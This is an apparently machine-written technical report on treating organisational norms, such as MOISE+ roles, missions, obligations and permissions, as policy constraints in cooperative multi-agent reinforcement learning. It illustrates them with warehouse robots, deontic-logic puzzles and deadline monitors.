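# Organisational norms as policy constraints in multi-agent reinforcement learning, with a reward threshold to meet

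## Learning teams, norms and the two requirements

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. An agent may be a warehouse robot, a program that defends a computer network or a character in a cooking game. In the cooperative form, all the agents receive the same reward, a number, at every step, and training adjusts their behaviour to increase the total reward.

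Organisational norms come from the study of multi-agent systems, whose designers borrow ideas such as role, group and duty from human societies. A norm is a rule about what an agent in a given role must, may or must not do, and when. Someone training a team of learning agents can require it both to follow a set of norms and to reach a minimum level of reward. The minimum applies to the average reward over many runs of the task, while the norms apply to the agents' behaviour within each run.

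### How a team learns from reward

In the simplest case, a single agent sees the full state of the environment. At each step, the agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state that depends partly on chance, and the agent receives a reward. A run from a start state to an end is an episode, and training consists of many episodes. The return is the total reward over one episode. The same behaviour can give different returns in different episodes, so learning methods aim to maximise the expected return, which is the average over these chance outcomes.

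An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it knows into an action, or into probabilities over actions. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sorts learning methods into two families. Value-based methods estimate how much reward will follow each action and favour actions with high estimates. Q-learning, the most famous of them, keeps an estimate Q(x, a) for action a in state x. After each step, it moves that estimate a fraction of the way towards r + γ max Q(x′, a′). Here r is the reward just received, x′ is the new state, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that lowers the weight of later reward. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, in the direction that raises the expected return.

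Learning is harder in a team because each agent sees only part of the state and does not see what the others are choosing. A central controller that received every observation and chose every agent's action would ease both problems, but the number of combined actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. Ten robots with five moves each have 5¹⁰ combinations at every step, almost ten million. Central control also needs fast, reliable communication the whole time the team is working.

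The usual compromise is centralised training for decentralised execution. During training, often in a simulator, the algorithm may use the true state and the policies of all agents. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations. A norm about what two robots do together is therefore easy to check in the simulator, where the algorithm has access to information about both. During execution, each robot may observe too little to know that the pair is about to break the norm.

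### The Dec-POMDP

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato defines it, in slightly different notation, as the tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩. Most papers write s for a state, but this report uses x because s is the reward threshold below.

| Symbol | Meaning | In a warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| I | the finite set of n agents | the robots |
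| S | the set of states x, with a probability distribution b₀ over start states | where every robot, shelf and load is |
| Aᵢ | the actions of agent i; one action per agent makes a joint action **a** | move, lift, put down, wait |
| T(x, **a**, x′) | the probability that joint action **a** in state x leads to x′ | wheels sometimes slip |
| R(x, **a**) | the reward, one number for the whole team | 1 for each delivery |
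| Ωᵢ | the observations that agent i can receive | what its own camera shows |
| O(**a**, x′, **o**) | the probability of the joint observation **o** after **a** has led to x′ | a shelf may hide a pallet |
| H | the horizon, the number of steps until the end | 500 steps |
| γ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1 | 1, if late deliveries count in full |

The horizon H and the discount γ each keep the total reward finite, so a model usually needs only one of them. If H is finite, γ can be 1. In *A MARL-based Approach for Easing MAS Organization Engineering*, Soulé, Jamont and colleagues (2025) train teams under organisational rules. They use a seven-item version of the model that leaves the set of agents and the horizon implicit and lets the reward depend on the next state as well.

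Because an agent does not see the state, it usually pays to remember. Its history hᵢ is the sequence of its own actions and observations so far in the episode. A local policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability of action aᵢ after history hᵢ, and a joint policy π is the collection of all the local policies. The probability of a joint action is the product of the separate probabilities:

π(**a** | **h**) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

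The product form means that agents who randomise do so independently, given their histories. They can base their choices on a shared random outcome only if all of them observe it.

The value of a joint policy is its expected return from the start of the episode:

V(π) = E( R(x₀, **a**₀) + γR(x₁, **a**₁) + γ²R(x₂, **a**₂) + … ), summed over the H steps

Anyone who knows T and O can compute this value backwards from the last step. The value is zero after the last step, and at any earlier joint history it is the expected reward of the next joint action plus γ times the expected value of the joint history that follows. Learning algorithms approximate this value by sampling episodes.

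Searching through all joint policies is feasible only in tiny problems. Amato counts 2^(2^H − 1) deterministic policies for an agent with two actions and two possible observations over H steps. For five steps, that is about 2.1 billion policies per agent and about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ joint policies for a team of two such agents.

Some researchers simplify the problem by letting each agent react only to its latest observation. Amato warns that such reactive policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory, although many common test problems do not expose this weakness. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained teams with and without memory on 37 scenarios in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* and found that memory was needed for high returns in only 43% of them. A norm can require memory even where high returns do not. For example, a reactive agent can earn full reward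 but break the rule "whoever opens the gate must later close it" if nothing in its present view shows who opened the gate.

### What norms add to a reward

Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, describe a set of norms as an explicit and formal specification of how agents ought to behave for the system to reach its overall objectives. Norms are typically obligations, permissions or prohibitions. An organisational specification lists the roles, the missions (sets of goals that an agent commits to as one unit) and the norms that tie missions to roles. Most of the work on learning teams uses the organisational model MOISE+. The overview *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems* (2015) describes an organisation in MOISE, the predecessor of MOISE+, as a normative set of rules that constrains the agents' behaviour.

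In practice, a reward is one number per step and rarely penalises everything that could go wrong, though a designer could in principle write every requirement into it. Safety is the clearest reason for adding norms. *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Soulé, Jamont and colleagues, 2025) uses a cyber-defence simulation as a test. The agents must counter attacks on a network while following strict security rules, so a team that stops an attack by breaking those rules has failed at its task.

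The same paper's title gives the authors' motives. Trained policies are usually neural networks, which an operator cannot read. If a robot holds the role of transporter, the operator knows roughly what it will do next and can recognise when it does something else. Roles also divide labour. In the paper's cooking task, a chef cooks and assembles dishes, an assistant chops and fetches ingredients, and a server carries the food to customers. This fixed division also shortens the search, since the chef need not explore the server's actions.

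High reward does not guarantee these qualities. When Soulé and colleagues trained teams on reward alone, the agents violated the organisational rules at rates of 7.1% to 12.3% across four environments. This shows that learning the task was not enough to make agents follow the rules, though they were not disobeying, since nobody had given them the rules. In teams with no norms at all, Tessera and colleagues found a related problem, that coordination often relied on a brittle coupling of simultaneous actions and less often on agents responding to what their partners had done earlier. Such a team may score well and still be hard to predict once anything about it changes.

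### Regimentation and sanction

A designer can enforce a norm through regimentation or sanctioning. Regimentation makes violations impossible, while sanctioning leaves agents free to violate the norm but imposes a consequence if they are detected. For example, if passengers must pay before boarding a train, a ticket barrier regiments the rule, while an inspector sanctions violations by fining passengers without tickets.

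Regimentation and sanctions can both start from the same description of what counts as a violation. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) defines a regimented norm as the set of all paths through the system that violate it. It defines a norm with a sanction as the same set plus a marker that becomes true when one of those paths occurs.

Regimentation guarantees compliance, but *Governing Governance* (2017) gives two drawbacks. It requires a barrier, either physical or in the agent's program, which cannot always be built. It also allows no exceptions, even for a driver who needs to exceed the speed limit in an emergency. Researchers on normative systems add that it reduces the agents' autonomy, an objection that is strongest when the agents belong to different owners. In a cooperative learning team, one designer trains all the agents, so the main reasons to leave violations possible are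 emergencies and norms that no barrier can enforce.

Sanctions rely on a longer chain of components, any of which can fail. Yan and colleagues describe a process in which a detector detects an action that a norm regulates, an evaluator determines whether the action complied and which sanction fits, and an executor applies the sanction. Two more components monitor whether the sanctions work and revise the rules if they don't. They also show that enforcement itself can need to be enforced. In their example, one agent misses a deadline and incurs a fine, another agent is obliged to apply the fine, and the system removes the second agent if it fails to do so. A sanction may also be a reward for compliance.

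An agent that cares only about its own payoff will weigh a sanction against what it gains by breaking the norm. Yan and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents compare the expected utility of conforming with that of violating, given the size of the penalty and the chance of detection. If a violation gains the agent g and is fined f with probability q, the agent does better on average by violating whenever g is greater than q × f. With a gain of 4, a fine of 10 and a 30% chance of detection, the expected fine is 3, so the agent breaks the norm. Deterrence therefore depends as much on monitoring as on the size of the fine.

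### The two requirements together

Let Π be the set of all joint policies in a given Dec-POMDP, and let Π_N be the subset that the organisational specification allows. The designer also names a reward threshold s, the least expected return that is acceptable. The problem is then:

find a joint policy π such that V(π) ≥ s and π ∈ Π_N

Whether a team can reach a given reward is an old question. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) defines the basic decision problem for Dec-POMDPs as whether any joint policy can earn a total reward of at least K, a whole number, in a fixed number of steps. In their work on organisation engineering, Soulé and colleagues describe solving the Dec-POMDP "sub-optimally" at the reward threshold s. Any joint policy that earns more than s is good enough, so the team does not have to find the best one, but there may be no policy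 that meets the threshold. *Assisting Multi-Agent System Design with MOISE+ and MARL* states the design task without a threshold, as maximising reward while respecting roles and goals. That version has a best joint policy whenever the norms leave a finite set to choose from, but that policy may still earn less than the designer needs.

V(π) counts only the task reward. The value function in Soulé and colleagues' paper on explainability and control also includes bonuses for pursuing missions and penalties for leaving a role, so a threshold on that function is a different requirement. On the strictest reading, Π_N contains only joint policies under which a violation has probability zero. A looser reading also allows policies whose average amount of violation stays within a stated limit.

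```
All joint policies
+--------------------------------------------------------------+
|                                                              |
|   Expected return at least s                                 |
|   +-----------------------------+                            |
|   |                             |                            |
|   |  earns enough,   +----------+--------------------+       |
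|   |  breaks norms    |  meets   |                    |       |
|   |                  |  both    |  keeps norms,      |       |
|   +------------------+----------+  earns too little  |       |
|                      |                               |       |
|                      +-------------------------------+       |
|                      Allowed by the specification            |
|                                                              |
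+--------------------------------------------------------------+
```

A warehouse team that cuts through a forbidden packing zone may still deliver enough to meet the reward threshold s, which places it in the left-hand set of the sketch. A team that stands still delivers nothing but breaks no prohibition, so it belongs in the right-hand set unless a norm obliges it to act. Raising s shrinks the left-hand set, and adding a norm can shrink the right-hand set but never enlarge it, so the two sets may no longer overlap. Soulé and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the team to allowed joint policies might prevent the learning algorithm from finding one that reaches the designer's minimum.

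### Two robots and one load

The calculations in later sections use a small example. Two robots carry one load together. In each episode, each robot chooses aisle A or aisle B at the same moment, and the episode then ends. Neither robot knows the other's choice when it makes its own. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) notes that this is true of Dec-POMDPs in general, where agents know only their own individual actions. The team's reward is as follows.

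| | Robot 2 takes A | Robot 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 takes A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Robot 1 takes B** | 0 | 6 |

The norm is that the two robots must not both be in aisle A. Either robot may enter A; only the combination is forbidden.

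## How an organisation states its norms

The norm that the two robots must not both be in aisle A is clear enough for a small example, but a norm for a working warehouse would also need to specify whether it applies at night, which robot is at fault if both enter, and what should happen next.

### The parts of a norm

A norm is easier to check once the designer has separated its parts. *What is an institution?* traces this approach to the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, whose "grammar of institutions" treats an institution as a set of separable elements. For a team of software agents, the parts are as follows.

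| Part | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Who has to follow the norm? | every transporter |
| Modality | Must they, may they, or must they not? | must |
| Content | What action or result is at issue? | deliver the load |
| Condition | When does the norm apply? | while an order is open |
| Deadline | By when? | within 20 steps |
| Consequence | What follows a breach? | the inventory manager reassigns the load |

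Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligations, permissions and prohibitions. It usually takes obligation as basic and writes O p for "p is obligatory". Then p is forbidden if O ¬p holds, where ¬p means "not p", and permitted otherwise.

A norm's modality also affects when a robot can break it. A robot breaks a prohibition as soon as it does the forbidden thing, but it breaks an obligation only when the deadline passes and the required thing is not done. If an obligation has no deadline, the robot can put it off until the episode ends without breaking it. A robot cannot break a permission, since it may use it or ignore it.

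### Roles and groups in MOISE+

MOISE+ splits this information across three linked specifications. *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2002) introduces them with a football team as the example. The structural specification covers roles and groups, the functional specification covers goals and plans, and the deontic specification gives roles their duties towards goals. The model combines structure with plans because a team with only plans has no guidance when none of them applies, and a team with only roles must work out a new joint plan every time it acts.

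In the structural specification, a role is a set of constraints that an agent accepts when it takes that role in a group. Roles can inherit from one another. If "attacker" is a sub-role of "player", most of what applies to players also applies to attackers. No agent can hold an abstract role, which exists only so that other roles can inherit from it.

Links connect a source role to a destination role. An acquaintance link lets agents in the source role hold information about agents in the destination role, a communication link lets them send messages, and an authority link lets them exercise control. An authority link includes a communication link, which in turn includes an acquaintance link. Sub-roles inherit links, so a coach with authority over players also has authority over attackers.

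Compatibility determines which roles one agent may hold together. Two roles are incompatible unless the designer declares otherwise.

A group specification lists the roles that agents can play in the group, its sub-groups, and the links and compatibilities that apply within and between groups. It also sets a cardinality, meaning a minimum and a maximum number, for each role and sub-group. A group is well formed when the number of agents in each role and the number of each sub-group are within these limits. *Moise tutorial* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2010) gives an example of a football team that combines cardinalities at two levels. The team must have exactly one leader, but no agent can play leader in the main team group. The defence and attack sub-groups each allow at most one leader and require none. The leader must therefore be in one of the sub-groups, but the designer does not have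 to decide which.

### Goals, plans and missions

The functional specification consists of schemes. A scheme is a tree with the team's overall goal at the top, and plans break each goal into sub-goals using one of three operators. In a sequence, the agents achieve the sub-goals in order. In a choice, they achieve exactly one of them. In a parallel plan, they must achieve all of them but may do so at the same time. Achieving every sub-goal does not always achieve the main goal, so a plan can also carry a success rate, such as 0.85, which the system updates from experience.

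A mission's goals come from a scheme, and an agent that commits to the mission tries each goal only after the team has achieved the earlier goals in the sequence. Each mission also has a cardinality, which sets the minimum and maximum number of agents. The 2002 paper uses a default of one or more agents, while the tutorial's default minimum is zero, so stating both numbers explicitly is safer.

The designer can also rank missions. If attacking ranks above substituting a player, an agent permitted to do either attends to the attack first. Most goals are finished once someone achieves them, but the tutorial also includes maintenance goals, such as keeping an aisle clear, which agents pursue as long as the scheme runs.

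### Obligations and permissions

The deontic specification consists of permissions and obligations. The permission per(ρ, m, tc) means that an agent in role ρ may commit to mission m under the time constraint tc. The obligation obl(ρ, m, tc) means that the agent ought to do so. Every obligation implies the matching permission, and sub-roles inherit both.

The 2002 version of MOISE+ has no prohibitions. An agent needs permission to commit to a mission, so omitting the permission in effect bans the agent from that mission. The deontic part of the specification refers only to missions, so this method cannot forbid an action, and a rule such as "do not enter the packing zone" has no natural place in the specification.

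The meaning of the time constraint changed between versions. In the 2002 paper, it is the set of periods in which the norm is valid, such as Sundays from 14:00 to 16:00. In the tutorial's example of a team writing a paper, it is a deadline that gives a writer one day to commit to a mission. The tutorial's specification language also lets the designer attach a condition to a norm.

The original definition of an obligation in MOISE+ requires an agent only to commit to a mission, but Jensen (2010), in *An Investigation of the Advantages of Organization-Centered Multi-Agent Systems*, explains it as a duty to complete the mission. A robot that commits and then stands still has kept the norm under the original definition but broken it under Jensen's. Anyone who reports a violation rate therefore has to state which definition they used.

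In the tutorial, an obligation is also in force only while the mission has fewer agents than its minimum. The football team has five midfielders, all obliged to commit to a mission that only one agent may take. Once one midfielder commits, the obligation on the other four lapses. Without this rule, at least four midfielders would be in breach whatever they did.

### A specification for a warehouse team

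The following specification is complete but small. It has up to two transporters, who move loads, and one inventory manager, who selects orders and keeps the stock records. In the plans, a comma stands for sequence, || for parallel execution and | for choice.

```
STRUCTURE
  roles            robot (abstract)
                   transporter, inventory_manager: sub-roles of robot
  group            warehouse_team
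                     transporter          1..2
                     inventory_manager    1..1
  links            robot -> robot                      communication
                   inventory_manager -> transporter    authority
  compatibilities  none

FUNCTIONING
  scheme fill_order      (monitoring scheme: recover_order)
    order_filled    = order_chosen , shipment_ready , stock_updated
    shipment_ready  = load_moved || papers_ready
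    load_moved      = moved_by_A | moved_by_B
    mission manage  = order_filled, order_chosen,
                      papers_ready, stock_updated      1..1
    mission move    = moved_by_A, moved_by_B           1..1

  scheme recover_order
    order_recovered   (a single goal)
    mission recover = order_recovered                  1..1

NORMS
  n1  permission   inventory_manager   manage    at any time
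  n2  obligation   transporter         move      within 20 steps
  n3  obligation   inventory_manager   recover   within 10 steps,

if n2 is unfulfilled
```

Suppose that two transporters are present. The inventory manager starts the scheme, makes the team responsible for it and commits to "manage". Both transporters then have 20 steps for one of them to commit to "move". If robot 1 commits, robot 2's duty ends, and robot 2 can no longer join because the mission is full. The first goal becomes available only once both missions are staffed. The manager chooses an order. Robot 1 then takes the load through aisle A or B while the manager prepares the papers, and the manager updates the stock once both have finished.

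If neither transporter commits in time, n2 is unfulfilled and the manager has 10 steps to commit to recovering the order. But n3 does not help if robot 1 commits and then never moves. The designer can cover that case by putting a deadline on the goal itself and adding a norm for missed goals, as Hübner and colleagues do in the tutorial's paper-writing example. Norm n1 also leaves a gap because it permits the manager to start an order but does not oblige it to, so a team that never begins work breaks no norm.

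An explicit organisation can slow a team down. Jensen programmed two teams for a version of the video game Bomberman, one with MOISE+ and one without. The MOISE+ team had more clearly structured code, but its agents sometimes waited for the organisation software to send their next goal. Its explorer had to wait for a new scheme after each exploration, whereas the other team's explorer chose a new place at once. The delay came from the software that managed the scheme, so a team could follow the same norms without that delay.

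The project's website, Moise, now distributes the software as part of the JaCaMo programming platform. In earlier work on robot soccer, *Using the moise+ for a cooperative framework of multi-agent system's reorganisation* selected a new organisation by reinforcement learning, whereas Soulé and colleagues keep the organisation fixed and train the agents within it.

### Norms on one agent and norms on the team

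"A transporter must not exceed walking speed" is a norm on one agent. An observer can check it from that robot's behaviour alone, and a breach has an obvious culprit. "At most two agents may hold the transporter role" is a norm on the team. In symbols, the two have different forms:

for every agent i in the role, φ(hᵢ) holds

|{ i : agent i holds the role }| ≤ 2

Here φ is the requirement and hᵢ is agent i's history. The second formula counts agents, so it can't be checked from one agent's history alone. When three robots hold the role, each would be within the limit if one of the others left.

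Software can enforce a maximum number of role holders by refusing further requests once the role is full. *Organisation Oriented Programming with Moise+ at the system and agent levels* (Hübner, 2009) describes three checks on an agent that asks for a role: the role must belong to the group, the number of holders must stay within the maximum, and the role must be compatible with every role the agent already holds in that group. The third robot fails the second check, so the violation never happens.

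A minimum is harder to enforce than a maximum, because refusing requests cannot make anyone join. One solution is to give one agent the duty to act when the numbers are wrong. In the tutorial's paper-writing example, the editor has one hour after a breach of a mission's cardinality to commit to a mission whose goal is to sanction the agent responsible, but someone still has to identify that agent.

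The rule about aisle A is also a norm on the team, but it concerns positions, which MOISE+ does not count. A designer could create a role, "user of aisle A", that at most one robot can hold, and block the aisle to any robot without it. The designer could also ban robot 2 from aisle A altogether. This individual norm guarantees compliance with the team norm, but it also stops robot 2 from entering while robot 1 is in aisle B, which the team norm allows.

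### Other organisational models

Organisational models differ mainly in which aspects of a team they describe. In *Modelling Dimensions for Agent Organizations*, Coutinho, Sichman and Boissier (2009) find at least four basic dimensions, including structure (roles and groups), interaction (the form of dialogues) and function. MOISE+ covers structure and function well but interaction only slightly.

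The Agent/Group/Role (AGR) model is simpler. In *From Agents to Organizations*, Ferber, Gutknecht and Michel (2003) build it from the three concepts in its name and leave goals and beliefs out of the organisation so that agents as simple as ants can take part. Every agent belongs to at least one group, and two agents may communicate only if they share a group. Outsiders cannot see what happens inside a group, which Ferber et al. consider a security advantage.

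AGR has two constraints on roles with no direct counterpart in MOISE+. A correspondence constraint automatically gives an agent a second role when it takes the first, as when a state's delegate becomes a representative in a national body. A dependence constraint lets an agent take a role only if it already holds another, as the director of a laboratory must be a researcher there. A MOISE+ compatibility only lets an agent hold two roles together. However, AGR has no goals, missions or deadlines, so it cannot express "deliver within 20 steps".

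Electronic institutions regulate the messages agents send. The designer defines scenes, such as an auction or a payment, and draws each one as a graph of the messages that agents in each role may send next. A further network determines how agents move between scenes. A message can also create a duty. For example, the winner of an auction may have to pay before leaving. In the warehouse, an electronic institution could require a transporter to answer each request with "accept" or "refuse" before sending anything else. MOISE+ links specify who may talk to whom, but not the order of messages. The weakness of electronic institutions for robots is that they don't cover physical actions, such as driving into an aisle.

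Virginia Dignum's OperA model also uses scenes but leaves agents more freedom within them. The designer specifies landmarks, which are intermediate results that the agents must reach in a given order, and the agents choose how to get from one to the next. An agent that takes a role also agrees to a contract, which can adapt the role to that agent. For example, one transporter's contract might limit it to loads of up to 20 kg because its motor is weak. In MOISE+, a role carries the same norms for every agent that holds it. MOISE+ is the only one of the four models whose basic elements include a bundle of goals with a minimum and maximum number of agents that commit to it.

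### When norms conflict

Agents may reach a situation in which they cannot follow every norm in a specification, even though each norm may be reasonable. Suppose a transporter must deliver an urgent load within 20 steps, and no robot may enter the packing zone while a person is inside. If the only route fast enough crosses the packing zone, and someone is there, the robot must break one of the two norms.

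Standard deontic logic cannot represent this case. It treats O p as true when p holds in every ideal situation, and it assumes that at least one ideal situation exists. Let d stand for delivering on time and e for entering the zone. The first norm is O d. Since d is impossible here without e, O e follows. The second norm is O ¬e, so e would have to be both true and false in an ideal situation. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so every action would be obligatory.

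The usual way to handle conflicting norms is to rank them and set aside lower-ranked ones until the rest are consistent. Legal systems have long preferred the norm from the higher authority, the later norm or the more specific norm, although these principles can conflict. MOISE+ ranks missions, but it cannot rank a mission against a prohibition. *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Vos, Fornara and colleagues, 2025) still lists conflicts between policies among the main challenges in the field.

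A designer who works only with rewards may never notice the conflict. With a penalty of 5 for a late delivery and 8 for entering the zone, an agent that maximises reward delivers late and loses 5. The designer sees a slightly lower return and cannot tell from it whether the robot was slow or the norms were impossible to satisfy together.

### Permissions as exceptions

A permission often matters because it makes an exception to a ban. Suppose that robots must not enter the packing zone, but a transporter with an urgent load may enter when nobody is inside. If p is permitted exactly when O ¬p does not hold, the ban and the permission contradict each other whenever a transporter has an urgent load and nobody is inside.

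Deontic logicians distinguish weak permission, which is the absence of a ban, from strong permission, which someone has explicitly granted. They treat a ban as a default that a more specific strong permission overrides. The designer could instead write the exception into the ban, as in "do not enter unless the load is urgent and the zone is empty". That works for one exception, but each new one means editing the ban again.

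In a reward function, the exception appears only as a missing penalty, which could mean that someone granted permission or that nobody thought about the case. The difference matters when a designer later adds a broader ban, because an explicit permission may still apply as an exception to it. De Vos and colleagues argue that, for computer policies in general, an agent's deviation may be justified because the programmed policy omitted something that the informal policy behind it allowed.

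### Duties that arise from a breach

Some duties apply only after an agent has broken another one. Logicians call them contrary-to-duty obligations. For example, a robot must not enter the packing zone, but if it does enter, it must sound an alarm. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such rules cause trouble for standard deontic logic. With e for entering and a for sounding the alarm, a version of his puzzle has four statements:

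1. The robot must not enter: O ¬e.
2. It ought to be that if the robot stays out, it does not sound the alarm: O(¬e → ¬a).
3. If the robot enters, it must sound the alarm: e → O a.
4. The robot enters: e.

Statements 1 and 2 imply O ¬a, while 3 and 4 imply O a, so the four statements are contradictory in the logic even though they are plainly consistent in ordinary language. Writing the third statement as O(e → a) removes the contradiction, but the statement then adds nothing because it follows from the first one alone. "If the robot enters, it must speed up", written the same way, also follows from the first statement.

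The standard treatment is a conditional obligation, O(a | e), which means that a holds in the best of the situations where e is true. The designer ranks staying out with the alarm silent first, entering and sounding the alarm second, and entering silently last. All three rules are now consistent, because staying out is best overall, silence is best for a robot that stays out, and sounding the alarm is best for one that has entered.

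A single penalty for entering the zone cannot rank entering with the alarm above entering silently. A robot that loses 5 once for entering loses the same amount whether or not it then sounds the alarm, so the penalty gives it no reason to do so. A further penalty of 3 for entering silently would give it a reason, but the designer has to think of this second duty and set a separate penalty for it.

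MOISE+ can state such duties directly when a norm's condition refers to the breach of another norm, as n3 does in the warehouse. Norm n3 is based on one in the tutorial's paper-writing example. If a writer does not commit to compiling the references within a day, the editor has three hours to commit to the sanctioning mission. The two duties fall on different agents, so a team that learns to follow the second needs the editor to find out that the writer has missed the deadline.

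## Turning norms into constraints on behaviour

A learning algorithm works with observations, actions and numbers, so a designer has to restate each written norm in those terms. The most general way is to treat a norm as a set of histories. If H_N is the set of histories that keep the norm, the strict requirement that a violation has probability zero becomes:

π ∈ Π_N exactly when P(**h** ∈ H_N | π) = 1

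This probability depends on the environment as well as the policy. A robot that always brakes one metre before the packing zone complies on a dry floor but may slide into the zone on a wet one. The same policy can therefore comply in the simulator and break the norm in the real warehouse.

In the example of two robots and one load, an episode has one step, so there are only four histories: AA, AB, BA and BB, with robot 1's aisle first. The norm forbids only AA. If robot 1 enters aisle A with probability p₁ and robot 2 with probability p₂, they break the norm with probability p₁p₂. Strict compliance requires that product to be zero, so at least one robot must never enter A.

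Longer episodes have far too many histories to list, so the designer needs a compact rule that sorts them. An agent with ten possible observation-action pairs per step has 10²⁰ conceivable histories after 20 steps.

### Labels and patterns

In their work on organisation engineering, Soulé and colleagues linked single observation-action pairs to parts of an organisation. For instance, sending an order is typical of a leader, so the designer can forbid some agents to send orders and require others to send them. Single pairs cannot express a rule about sequence. MOISE+MARL, the framework in their paper on explainability and control, uses whole histories instead.

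The designer first gives every observation and action a label, such as "at shelf" or "lift". Without labels, a rule about camera images would hardly ever apply, because a camera almost never produces exactly the same image twice. But someone has to foresee every observation that matters. Soulé and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote their specifications to cover all observations, so their agents never met a situation that the rules did not handle.

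A trajectory pattern then describes a set of histories in terms of labels. Their example is:

[o₁, a₁, [o₂, a₂]⟨0,2⟩]⟨1,*⟩

| Symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|
| [ | the outer block begins |
| o₁, a₁ | the agent observes o₁ and takes action a₁, once, since no count follows |
| [o₂, a₂] | an inner block: the agent observes o₂ and takes action a₂ |
| ⟨0,2⟩ | the inner block occurs between zero and two times |
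| ] | the outer block ends |
| ⟨1,*⟩ | the outer block occurs at least once, with no upper limit |

Let o₁ be "at shelf", a₁ "lift", o₂ "aisle blocked" and a₂ "wait". The pattern is then a lift followed by at most two waits, and Soulé and colleagues define the set as the histories that contain such a block. The history of a robot that lifts a load and waits five times still matches, because it contains the lift and the pattern allows zero waits. The limit of two excludes nothing unless the pattern has to account for the whole history, so a designer who wants to limit waiting must check how the software matches patterns.

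Patterns also have no symbol for "or" or "not". For rules that need them, the designer can write a short program that reads a history and returns 1 or 0.

### Constraint guides and linkers

MOISE+MARL uses these tests in three kinds of function, which Soulé and colleagues call constraint guides.

| Guide | What it reads | What it returns | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role action guide | the agent's history and its new observation | the actions that the role expects, each with a hardness from 0 to 1 | at the edge of the packing zone: turn or wait |
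| Role reward guide | the same, plus the chosen action | a penalty if the role does not expect that action, otherwise 0 | −2 for driving on |
| Goal reward guide | the agent's history | a bonus if the history contains the goal's pattern | +5 after "at drop-off, put down" |

The role action guide narrows the agent's choice of actions, and at the default hardness of 1 it does so strictly. The two reward guides change the agent's reward without narrowing its choice. In the software, a layer between the agents and the environment applies all three guides at every step.

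Linkers connect the guides to the organisation. One linker assigns each agent a role, another gives each role an action guide or a reward guide, and a third gives each goal its goal reward guide. The definition makes the link between agents and roles one-to-one. Read literally, it prevents two transporters from sharing a role, so the designer of the warehouse team would need separate "transporter 1" and "transporter 2" roles with identical guides.

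### What the translation leaves out

Soulé and colleagues carry over only roles, missions with their goals, permissions, and obligations. They leave out links and compatibilities because they regard these as inherent to the roles, and plans, cardinalities and preferences because they consider the goals and missions sufficient to account for them.

Some of what the translation omits is unnecessary. For example, when the designer fixes every agent's role before training, the team does not need rules about which roles an agent may combine. Other omissions change the norms. Norm n2 in the warehouse specification releases one transporter as soon as the other commits to the mission "move". The translation has no act of commitment and no limit on the number of agents in a mission, so both transporters keep an incentive to move the same load. In the translation, an obligation also differs from a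 permission only in the weight of its bonus, and missing a deadline only ends that bonus.

The sequence of goals is also lost unless the designer writes it into the patterns, which works when one agent does everything. In the warehouse, however, the manager chooses the order, a transporter moves the load and the manager updates the stock, so neither agent's history necessarily shows whether the steps happened in the right sequence. Norm n3 has the same problem, because a guide that reads the manager's history can detect the transporters' missed deadline only if the manager observes it.

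The translation also adds a way to forbid an action, which the 2002 version of MOISE+ lacked.

### A monitor for a reporting deadline

In the formal model of MOISE+MARL, the guides take an agent's whole history as input, but the agent's policy takes only its latest observation. Under the norm "after picking up a hazardous crate, report within three steps", a robot may therefore be unable to tell whether it owes a report. The reactive agent had the same problem with the rule about closing the gate.

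To track this, a monitor needs five states: no report due, three steps left, two steps left, one step left, and broken. After each step, it moves to the state given in the table.

| Current state | Robot picks up a hazardous crate | Robot reports | Robot does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| None due | 3 left | None due | None due |
| 3 left | 2 left | None due | 2 left |
| 2 left | 1 left | None due | 1 left |
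| 1 left | Broken | None due | Broken |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

If the robot picks up another hazardous crate while a report is due, the clock keeps running towards the earlier deadline. Tracking that deadline is enough, because a report in time for the earlier crate is also in time for the later one. The two histories below differ at step 5.

| Step | Compliant history | Monitor | Violating history | Monitor |
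|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | move | None due | move | None due |
| 2 | pick up hazardous crate | 3 left | pick up hazardous crate | 3 left |
| 3 | move | 2 left | move | 2 left |
| 4 | move | 1 left | move | 1 left |
| 5 | report | None due | move | Broken |
| 6 | move | None due | report | Broken |

The late report at step 6 does not repair the breach. A duty to report late rather than never would be a contrary-to-duty obligation and would need its own monitor.

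### Giving the agent the monitor's state

Suppose the robot's policy uses only its current view, which never shows whether a report is due. It must then report with the same probability ρ at every step. It misses a deadline with probability (1 − ρ)³, so ρ must be at least 0.785 to keep this below 1%. The robot would spend more than three quarters of its time reporting. If its input includes the monitor's state, it needs to report only once per hazardous crate.

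In a Dec-POMDP, the reward depends only on the current state and joint action. A penalty for missing the deadline does not fit that form because it depends on what happened three steps earlier. The designer can make it fit by replacing each state x with the pair (x, q), where q is the monitor's state. Since q and the latest event determine the next q, a rule about histories can then be applied one step at a time.

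Each such monitor multiplies the number of states by five, so three norms of this kind multiply it by 125. A neural network can take each monitor's state as a separate input, which avoids listing the combinations, but it still has to learn how to act in them. An agent that remembers its whole history could also work out q itself, if that history contains the relevant events.

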